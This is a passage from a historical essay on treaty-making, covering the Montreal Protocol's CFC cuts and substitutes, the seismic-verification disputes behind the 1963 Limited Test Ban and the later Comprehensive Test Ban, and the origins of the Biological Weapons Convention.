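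These trade rules also partly substituted for inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, which the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, drafted in May 1987, said inspections for undeclared CFC plants would be expensive and probably ineffective because inspectors would have to search such large areas. Trade rules could at least keep such plants' output out of international commerce. Benedick recommended strong monitoring and reporting, and a study of whether special teams could investigate alleged violations. In the treaty, governments settled for annual reports on their own production, imports and exports.

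Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need them for refrigeration. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told a Senate committee that an Indian diplomat had said to him that this was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. The negotiators offered countries with low consumption a delay, which they would lose if their use per person rose above a limit. The July draft left open whether the limit would be 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms and whether the delay would be five or ten years. The treaty settled on 0.3 kilograms and ten years. Reinstein remembers developing countries as basically absent, but this is an exaggeration, since experts from Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Kenya and Nigeria had attended the Leesburg workshop.

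China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund could cover the $2 million difference. Both countries then joined. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a chapter from the UN climate panel, links their entry to the fund. In an interview in *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel 2023), the legal scholar Charles Sabel says the decisive argument in China was that it could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries. The trade rules and the fund probably both mattered, and neither had been part of NRDC's 1986 plan. But NRDC did help protect the fund. When the White House tried to withdraw American support for it, Doniger told the newspapers, and the administration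 backed down.

### The fight inside the Reagan administration

Few people in Washington objected to freezing CFC use. The fight was over the cuts, especially the step that would raise the total reduction from 20% to 50%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the Commerce and Agriculture departments and the budget office. The State Department and the EPA said that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because it would persuade people that the problem was solved.

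They also disagreed about what would happen if governments did nothing further. Under one option, the additional 30% cut would take effect only if a majority of members approved it. Under another, it would take effect automatically unless two-thirds voted to stop it. One question in Benedick's guidance was whether the certainty of an automatic cut would better encourage companies to develop substitutes. Environmental groups strongly favoured the automatic cut, and so did Canada and the Nordic countries, while the European Community and Japan preferred to require majority approval.

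In May the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical, produced a cost-benefit analysis. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, released it with other records of the dispute. The economists estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. They estimated that the additional 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and thought it was also worth the cost.

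These figures support the first cut far more strongly than the second, which accounts for only about 7% of the lives saved. They rest on uncertain projections over many decades, though they leave out cataracts and non-fatal cancers. The economists could compare the cuts because the draft now had percentages and dates, which a call to "ban CFCs" would not have included.

On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick credits George Shultz, the secretary of state, and the National Security Archive thinks the economists must also have played a major role. Doniger thinks the turning point was a newspaper story that he prompted by telling reporters that Hodel wanted people to protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Hodel was widely ridiculed. All three may have contributed,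 but there is no record of what changed Reagan's mind.

### The treaty and the memories of it

Participants later remembered the timetable differently. In the text that governments adopted, the 50% cut began only in mid-1998. Reinstein recalls an agreement in Montreal to cut by 50% by 1992. Doniger, NRDC's witness to the talks, remembers 50% over ten years, which is much closer to the adopted text. The table gives the limits on consumption in industrialised countries, relative to 1986 levels.

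| Cut in the main CFCs | Draft, July 1987 | Treaty, September 1987 | Revision, London 1990 | Revision, Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1 year after entry into force | Mid-1989 | | |
| 20% | 4 years after | Mid-1993 | 1993 | |
| 50% | 8 or 10 years after | Mid-1998 | 1995 | |
| 75% | | | | 1994 |
| 85% | | | 1997 | |
| 100% | | | 2000 | 1996 |

Doniger had asked for a complete phase-out by about 1996, and governments eventually chose that date. In the 1987 treaty, however, they agreed to only half of that cut, over a longer period. The treaty also left out CFC-22, one of the chemicals on NRDC's list, because it does less damage to ozone. Manufacturers adopted it as a substitute, and governments later had to phase it out too.

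### The missing substitutes

When governments signed the treaty, nobody could have written a complete list of replacements. Sabel reports that experts at the time thought the best efforts would yield working substitutes for about half of the products. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that RAND had earlier put the largest possible cut in American CFC use at 25%, whatever the price, and that the National Academy of Sciences had put it at 50%. Advocates could not prove these estimates wrong, because the companies had the technical knowledge.

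DuPont, the largest CFC maker, revealed some of that knowledge by accident. At one of the meetings that followed the lawsuit, its representative presented a paper on other compounds the company had investigated. He said that some would work as refrigerants, solvents or foam-blowing agents, but that they cost more than CFCs and could not compete. He thought this showed that there were no practical alternatives, but Doniger thought there were, because the compounds would be competitive once CFCs were off the market.

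Compounds that could replace CFCs existed, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic and learn to make them in bulk. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, after the first alarm about ozone, and revived the work in 1986, before the Montreal Protocol. So companies were already developing some substitutes when governments agreed on cuts, partly because of earlier pressure from scientists and campaigners.

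The Montreal Protocol sped up companies' work on substitutes for CFCs. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Rival producers pooled their toxicity tests. In 1988 observers didn't expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not destroy ozone, before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990.

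Companies that used CFCs found other substitutes themselves. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and the American military required its use. Then AT&T and a small company called Petroferm introduced a cleaner made from citrus fruit, and other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's replacements.

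The refrigeration industry moved more slowly. Its use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, while manufacturers waited for the chemical companies to find a replacement that needed little redesign. Here campaigners did supply a substitute. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators using hydrocarbons, a technology that other manufacturers had rejected. Four years later hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. They made no headway in North America, partly because of American safety rules.

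Greenpeace's refrigerator came five years after the treaty, and by the time it succeeded, manufacturers already knew that CFCs would be phased out. If campaigners had needed a working refrigerator before asking for a restriction, they would probably have had to wait for an industry with little reason to build one.

### Panels and deadlines that could move

These discoveries led to tighter limits through the treaty's revision procedure. Members had to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. The July draft had provided only for a panel of scientists, but the adopted text also covered environmental, technical and economic expertise. Reinstein dates the panel on technology and economics to a meeting in The Hague in October 1988. Engineers from companies that used or made the chemicals served on its committees, so the governments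 setting the deadlines had advice from people who knew whether a substitute worked.

Under this arrangement, a company could exaggerate the difficulty of replacing its product, but other companies on the same committee might want to sell the replacement. Industry had also influenced the earlier talks, though less openly. Benedick says his delegation came across an official European instruction written on Atochem's letterhead.

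British researchers reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but NASA scientist Robert Watson advised the experts at Leesburg not to let it influence the treaty until researchers understood its cause. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and implicated CFCs in the Antarctic losses. DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out the same month. Falkner argues that DuPont's decision did more to change the negotiations than the science alone, since the company could have defended the existing treaty as a reasonable compromise.

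The voting rules let governments act on the new evidence. The lawyers who prepared the July draft had been unsure whether a majority decision would bind countries that voted against it. Under the adopted treaty, two-thirds of the members, if they represented at least half of total consumption, could change the timetable for chemicals already on its list. The change bound every member, and no government had to ratify it. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the countries that accepted it. Governments could therefore bring forward the date for CFCs in 1990 and again in 1992 without starting a new treaty.

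Several years after asking for a phase-out, NRDC was still working on the details and drafting some of the mechanisms itself. It pressed for the 1990 revision and for legislation that made the phase-out American law, and it negotiated a standard with the car-repair industry for recycling the gas in air conditioners. Doniger had also helped members of Congress write bills.

### A firm goal with an open method

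Sabel and Victor (2022), in *Fixing the Climate*, present the Montreal Protocol as a success of experimentalist governance. Under this approach, governments set a demanding goal, companies and officials who know the problem firsthand try different methods, and everyone regularly compares results and adjusts the goal. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014) also uses the protocol as its example. In a 2022 interview with Brookings, Victor stressed that experimenting in many places is not enough without a central review to work out what succeeded.

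On this account, companies cooperate because they fear something worse. Sabel calls the threat a penalty default and compares it to a judge telling a divorcing couple to share the information needed for a sensible settlement, or have their property divided in a way that suits neither of them. NRDC's lawsuit posed such a threat to American companies, which might have faced rules that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

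The orchard town's council could similarly announce that K will be illegal in five years, and let a committee of growers, residents and farm advisers recommend extensions for orchards that have tried the alternatives without success. A grower who keeps quiet about what works would risk seeing the committee adopt a neighbour's method instead.

Critics think the CFC phase-out was too easy a case to prove much. The political theorist Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, points out that a small number of companies made CFCs and that the newer chemicals were more profitable for the major producers. She puts the value of CFC production at $2.2 billion in 1987, compared with $2.5 trillion in oil and gas revenue in 2019. *Do Montreal! A Review Article* similarly suggests that experimentalist governance works well when the technical challenge is clearly defined and the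 effects stay largely within one industry.

The evidence supports much of this. Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, got only about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs, so it could stop making them and remain a large chemical company. In Gamson's terms, campaigners were not trying to displace their opponents.

But the profits from the alternatives were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont's own representative had said that the alternatives could not compete with CFCs, and they became profitable only when governments began phasing out the cheaper CFCs. The small number of CFC makers also doesn't explain how electronics companies stopped using CFCs, since those companies found their own replacements. The open method was safe because of the time allowed. Sri Lanka's farmers had to replace their fertiliser almost at once, but CFC users had until 1998 to halve their consumption, and a review would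 have revealed an early failure before the deepest cuts began.

### Later compliance

World consumption of CFCs peaked in 1989 and is now close to zero, according to PlenaMata. The phase-out was faster and cheaper than the negotiators had expected. Every country has joined the treaty, and most have met their deadlines.

HFCs, one group of substitutes, do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut them by about 85% over the following decades. The treaty's procedures made this agreement easier to reach, though choosing different substitutes would have been better. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace had objected to HFCs in refrigerators.

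A UN-backed assessment in 2022 found that the ozone layer was on course to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates assume that countries keep to the rules, and not everyone has. Smuggling led members to adopt a licensing system for imports and exports in 1997. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

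Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers told undercover investigators that they used the banned chemical because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Official reports had missed the whole episode. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, but they needed monitoring stations downwind to locate the factories. Much of the world had no station close enough, so nobody established where the rest of the increase came from.

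## Checking compliance: the nuclear test ban

Air samples helped expose the factories that kept using CFC-11, and they reveal open-air nuclear explosions even more readily. But a bomb exploded deep underground may release nothing into the air. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued from 1958 to 1963 about how to detect underground tests, and in the end they banned only the tests they could detect from outside.

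### The demand to stop testing

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Its radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. That April Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" to stop test explosions at once, even if an agreement on making and storing the weapons had to wait. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and more than 9,000 scientists had signed it by early 1958.

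In November 1957, a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* calling on all countries to suspend testing immediately. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, wrote the text and 48 prominent Americans signed it. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes its argument that a halt would offer "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". Women Strike for Peace joined the campaign in November 1961, when many parents were worried about fallout in milk.

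These demands were broad but clear, since a bomb test is a single event that needs little definition. However, none of the four campaigns explained how one government would know that another had stopped testing.

Some opponents of a test ban disputed the danger from fallout. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons, argued that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The more lasting objection was about checking compliance. The American government had held since 1946 that an arms agreement without adequate checks was worthless, while the Soviet government wanted to agree on the ban first and discuss checks afterwards.

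### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion in the air sends out sound waves, a pulse of radio energy and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect a few days later. Under the ocean, the sound of even a small explosion can travel 10,000 kilometres. Scientists on both sides thought they could detect such tests fairly easily.

In September 1957 the United States carried out a test in Nevada called Rainier, the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the rock. It released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). The only sign of it at a distance was the seismic waves it sent through the Earth. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size, so a monitor has to show that a particular tremor was not an earthquake.

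Seismologists of the time told bombs from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. A bomb pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. One clear downward movement is enough to rule out a bomb. But weak waves often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. A cheating government could also reverse the record by switching a few wires.

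### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out a monitoring system before governments negotiated a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that the question was political, but accepted in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with a Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada and delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

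Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how Washington balanced its panel. James Fisk, the chairman, was neutral, Robert Bacher moderately favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence opposed one. Pauling and Cousins were not members. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the US State Department sent only three junior observers.

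The conference had to decide how many control posts the world needed. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650, because at least five stations had to record a clear first movement. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which could identify 90% of explosions of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his design.

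Penney's network would have left 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more unexplained, and inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious ones. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, Herbert Scoville counted three major Soviet concessions: foreign observers on flights to collect debris, 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each, and the principle of inspection. He also doubted that the Soviets planned to cheat, since they had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests. A government planning to cheat would have welcomed the less sensitive system that the West suggested.

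The experts designed most of a verification system in less than eight weeks, but left open who would staff the posts and who could order an inspection. The Soviets wanted every member of the control commission to have a veto. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin.

### New data and a big hole

Before the suspension began, the United States exploded several more devices underground in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviets that the new data made detection look much harder, and that the network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton bombs, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

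*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the true figure for the Soviet Union and China was about zero. Romney had combined several estimates, and later measurements changed all of them in the same direction.

| Question | Estimate around 1959 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude the Geneva network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
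| Size of bomb that registers magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet test site |

The factor in the last row made a large difference. A five-kiloton bomb would register about magnitude 4.4 by the formula Romney was apparently using, but about 5.0 at the main Soviet site, because the rock there transmitted the energy better. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so a monitor would have to distinguish the bomb from only about a quarter as many earthquakes at 5.0 as at 4.4.

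American and Soviet seismologists met again in Geneva in late 1959 and drew opposite conclusions from the same explosions. The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton bomb would register magnitude 3.65, and the Soviets 4.2. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year above their figure, while the Soviets eventually expected 3,000 above theirs. Later measurements in Nevada gave 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the estimates. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviets privately doubted their arguments.

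The Americans also presented a theory about how to cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton test might then look like a one-kiloton test. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, presented the theory with Latter and recalled that the Russians seemed stunned.

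Test explosions confirmed that cavities muffled the signal, but by a factor of less than 300. An American panel had thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Digging such a cavity was also harder than expected. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of only 100 tons, to be ready in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

### Twenty inspections or three

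In 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75. They still disagreed on inspections and on how long to suspend the smaller tests. In May the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and relations deteriorated. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the Americans followed two weeks later.

| Date | American and British position on inspections a year | Soviet position |
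|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| 1960 | About 20 | No fixed quota |
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis | 12 to 20, then an unspecified smaller number | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered because nobody could yet identify every tremor. In 1962 the Americans estimated that 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more would occur in the Soviet Union each year. If one of 12 such events is a secret test and inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 25% chance of reaching the test and seven have a 58% chance. If three of the 12 are tests, the chances of reaching at least one rise to 62% and 95%. These figures assume that inspectors would find proof at the right site, which might require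 drilling hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

Part of the quarrel over the number of inspections came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the Kennedy administration would accept two to four, and he persuaded his colleagues to offer two or three. According to Wittner, Khrushchev felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. James Goodby, an American official who took part in the talks, told ADST that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with only three inspections. The Americans thought they might be able to defend five if the Soviets first described what inspectors could do, but the Soviets refused to discuss that until the West accepted three.

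Both governments also cared about what else inspectors might see. Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was, and more accurate seismographs would not have removed that concern.

### The treaty that needed no inspectors

Early in 1962 Goodby decided that a complete ban was probably unachievable, so he proposed offering two treaties. That summer he and Thomas Pickering, a junior member of the American delegation in Geneva, wrote most of a short text banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went through five drafts with the British before showing the text to the Defense Department. On 27 August the two governments presented the short treaty alongside a comprehensive one with an international commission, monitoring stations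 and a quota of inspections. The Soviets rejected the comprehensive treaty because of the inspections and the shorter one because it allowed underground tests.

The Cuban missile crisis that October made both leaders more eager to reduce tension. Cousins met Khrushchev twice, in December 1962 and April 1963, carrying messages from Kennedy. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech on peace and wrote a draft that the president's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. When negotiators met in Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev refused even one inspection (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The negotiators finished in ten days, with a text almost identical to the one from 1962.

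Goodby described his own role in an interview decades later, but the similarity of the texts supports his account. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which has five short articles, doesn't mention verification, because each government could watch for forbidden tests from outside. The campaigners had asked for an end to testing, and two officials had worked out which part of that demand the governments could accept.

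To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did little to restrain the arms race, and governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

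### How much the movement achieved

Wittner considers the movement decisive, and calls the public concern that SANE and similar groups helped generate a key factor behind the 1958 moratorium. Officials' statements support him. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later warned that the political losses from further testing would outweigh "the slight military gains", according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than arms controllers in the government, with persuading Kennedy.

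Wittner's account of Cousins's diplomacy relies heavily on Cousins's memoir, but Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, agreed that Cousins's April meeting with Khrushchev "helped to make history". Goodby thought that Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, did more than anyone else to keep the talks going. Burr and Montford stress Kennedy's fear that China and other countries would build bombs. American opinion was also less hostile to testing than the movement's size might suggest. According to the JFK Library, a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans approved of testing by two to one.

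The movement probably had the most influence on whether governments felt they had to act, and the least on the terms. Its most persuasive complaint was about fallout, which governments could deal with without ending nuclear tests. Once they did, the pressure eased. Kimball and Boese say that the treaty's success unexpectedly weakened the push for a comprehensive ban. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes how public involvement fell to a low level after 1963. Wittner, writing in Peace Magazine, adds that activists were tired and that many turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

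A more specific demand might have prevented this outcome. Campaigners could have said from the start that a ban had to cover underground tests, and stated how many inspections they would defend. But the Senate might still have rejected that number, leaving the movement with no treaty.

### Did the demand for proof cost the comprehensive ban?

Governments never built the Geneva network, but Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. With the network, governments could probably have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, a tenfold improvement.

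The main advance was a new way of telling bombs from earthquakes. Some seismic waves pass through the Earth's interior, while others spread along its surface. An underground bomb produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose interior waves are equally strong. Seismologists published evidence of this in 1963 and developed it into a reliable method over the following years, too late for the Moscow talks. The global network of about 125 standard seismographs that the United States set up in the early 1960s could identify events down to magnitude 4.5 this way, although it needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

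The dispute over verification had helped to fund this work. The 1959 panel that examined Latter's theory also recommended a large research programme, and US government funding for seismology then rose more than thirtyfold. The field's new instruments later helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics. Much of the knowledge about monitoring also came from observing underground tests that a comprehensive treaty would have banned. Negotiators in 1963 could not have known how well monitoring would work, and they might have learned more slowly if the tests had stopped.

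But the demand for proof also gave opponents a reason to refuse a ban without saying that they wanted to keep testing. According to a once-secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the agency, which favoured a ban, thought by 1965 that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. On that estimate, the West could have accepted Khrushchev's old offer, but he had withdrawn it. By May 1966 only about one earthquake a year above magnitude 4.75 remained unidentified.

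The Joint Chiefs changed their argument. In December 1964 they said they did not oppose a "truly effective" comprehensive ban with adequate verification. In January 1966 they said such a treaty would harm national security, and in February 1967 they urged the government to cut back its efforts toward any further limits. The Chiefs wanted to test warheads for shooting down missiles. Seaborg wrote that summer that a new generation of weapons would require tests through 1970.

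The Soviet government may not have wanted a ban by then either. Its diplomats told the Americans in 1966 that refusing to accept the risk of one or two secret tests meant not wanting a treaty. But later that year, British officials concluded that the Soviets themselves wanted to keep testing.

Some of the remaining doubts were legitimate. William Raborn, the director of the CIA, pointed out that even if his agency were convinced of a violation, it could not publish its secret evidence to prove it to others. Alva Myrdal of Sweden offered a partial answer in 1966, which she called "verification by challenge". A government suspected of cheating would have to provide data, and if it failed to clear itself, its accuser could take the case to the UN Security Council or leave the treaty. The landmine treaty later used a similar procedure for requesting clarification.

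The insistence on proof protected the 1963 treaty, which would probably have failed in the Senate if it had banned underground tests and allowed only three inspections. The insistence also led both sides to argue over the wrong numbers for several years. It is less clear that it prevented a comprehensive ban, since better monitoring did not produce one in the 1960s. Governments can also do without proof, as they did when they banned biological weapons in 1972.

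### Building the network before the treaty

Work on verification continued even though there was no treaty. *The GSE Story* (2025), a history by Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who took part, traces the next system to two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. After a 1973 meeting in Geneva, they concluded that occasional conferences of experts would never produce anything concrete. The UN-linked disarmament conference set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, at the urging of Sweden and other countries. The group's members came from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them, including India, Egypt and Sweden.

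The group had to specify a global network of stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process the data. At first, analysts at each station measured their seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex. The group tested larger data exchanges in worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991. A third trial, from 1995 to 2000, grew into the prototype for the treaty's monitoring system. In Kingdon's terms, these specialists were refining a proposal in the policy stream while politicians were occupied with other matters.

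Campaigners also helped to show that verification was possible. In 1986 NRDC, the group that had sued over CFCs, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. That summer American seismologists installed instruments in Kazakhstan, near the Soviet site. In 1962 the Soviet Union had offered to host a few automatic stations, but now it was letting a private American group bring in scientists and equipment. The project gave campaigners evidence that the Soviets would accept monitoring. It was not a worldwide system, which the Group of Scientific Experts was already designing, and it depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had suspended his country's tests and wanted the United States to do the same.

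An American testing moratorium began in 1992, after the Cold War ended. Formal negotiations started in Geneva in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring network includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously and can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. Other stations record sound in the air and oceans and sample the air for radioactive particles. An inspection requires the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, so no country can order or veto one alone.

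As of late 2026, the treaty has not entered into force. Its drafters required 44 named states with nuclear technology to ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. By 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified.

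Most of the network has nevertheless been running for years, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Governments cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. On-site inspection was also one of the points that the negotiators of 1963 could not agree on.

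## A ban without inspections: biological weapons

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons without routine inspections while the nuclear powers were still arguing over inspections of underground tests. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else to do so. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, violated it for almost twenty years.

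### What the scientists asked for

In the mid-1960s the United States was spraying herbicides on forests and crops in Vietnam and using irritant gases there. Its army was also developing biological weapons but not using them. In August 1966 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, began planning a petition to President Johnson. In a letter inviting colleagues to sign, Meselson warned that American policies were putting "existing restraints" on chemical and biological weapons at risk. The Federation of American Scientists agreed to send the petition to its members.

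By December, more than 5,000 scientists had signed the letter, according to Kramer (1966) in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper. Kramer reported that the signatories included 17 Nobel Prize winners. Four scientists took the letter to the White House in February 1967 and, according to Kramer, met Johnson's science adviser and the deputy head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for an hour and a half.

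The scientists asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use biological weapons. The demand named the acts and the government that should give them up, but it concerned only use. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes the petition as opposing any future development of biological weapons, which goes further than the wording Kramer reported at the time. A promise not to start something needs no timetable, substitute or inspectors, so the scientists could make their demand without a plan.

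They lost on the weapons in use in Vietnam, where American aircraft kept spraying crops until early 1971. But they eventually got much more than they had asked for on biological weapons, which the army had never used there.

Meselson was also advising officials in private. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had been his colleague at Harvard, and the Nixon Foundation says the two discussed the subject after running into each other at an airport. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His announcement left open whether this included toxins, the poisons that living things produce, which chemists can sometimes make without the organism. Nixon renounced those too in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits the toxin decision to Meselson alone.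 That probably overstates his role, since government departments had also been reviewing the question, but he was a campaigner who helped settle what a restriction covered.

Meselson did not write the treaty, but in Kingdon's terms he belonged to both clusters. He helped draw attention to biological weapons and worked with the specialists who prepared the policy options.

### From a British paper to a Soviet text

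In 1968, British officials were looking for a disarmament measure to follow the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. That August, Britain gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper proposing to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and first. Until then, governments had discussed the two together. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both in war, but it did not ban making or keeping them, and many of its members had reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

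Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a full British draft on 10 July 1969. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed a separate treaty, as did many non-aligned countries. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says that Nixon's renunciation helped change their minds. Nixon had also announced his support for the British proposal.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and presented a draft on biological weapons alone. After private negotiations, the Americans and Soviets presented separate but identical drafts on 5 August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The *Financial Times* reported the next day that Britain had refused to sponsor the text, according to a cutting in CBW Events' document collection, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 28 September Britain was one of 12 sponsors of a revised version. The UN General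 Assembly approved it that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov records.

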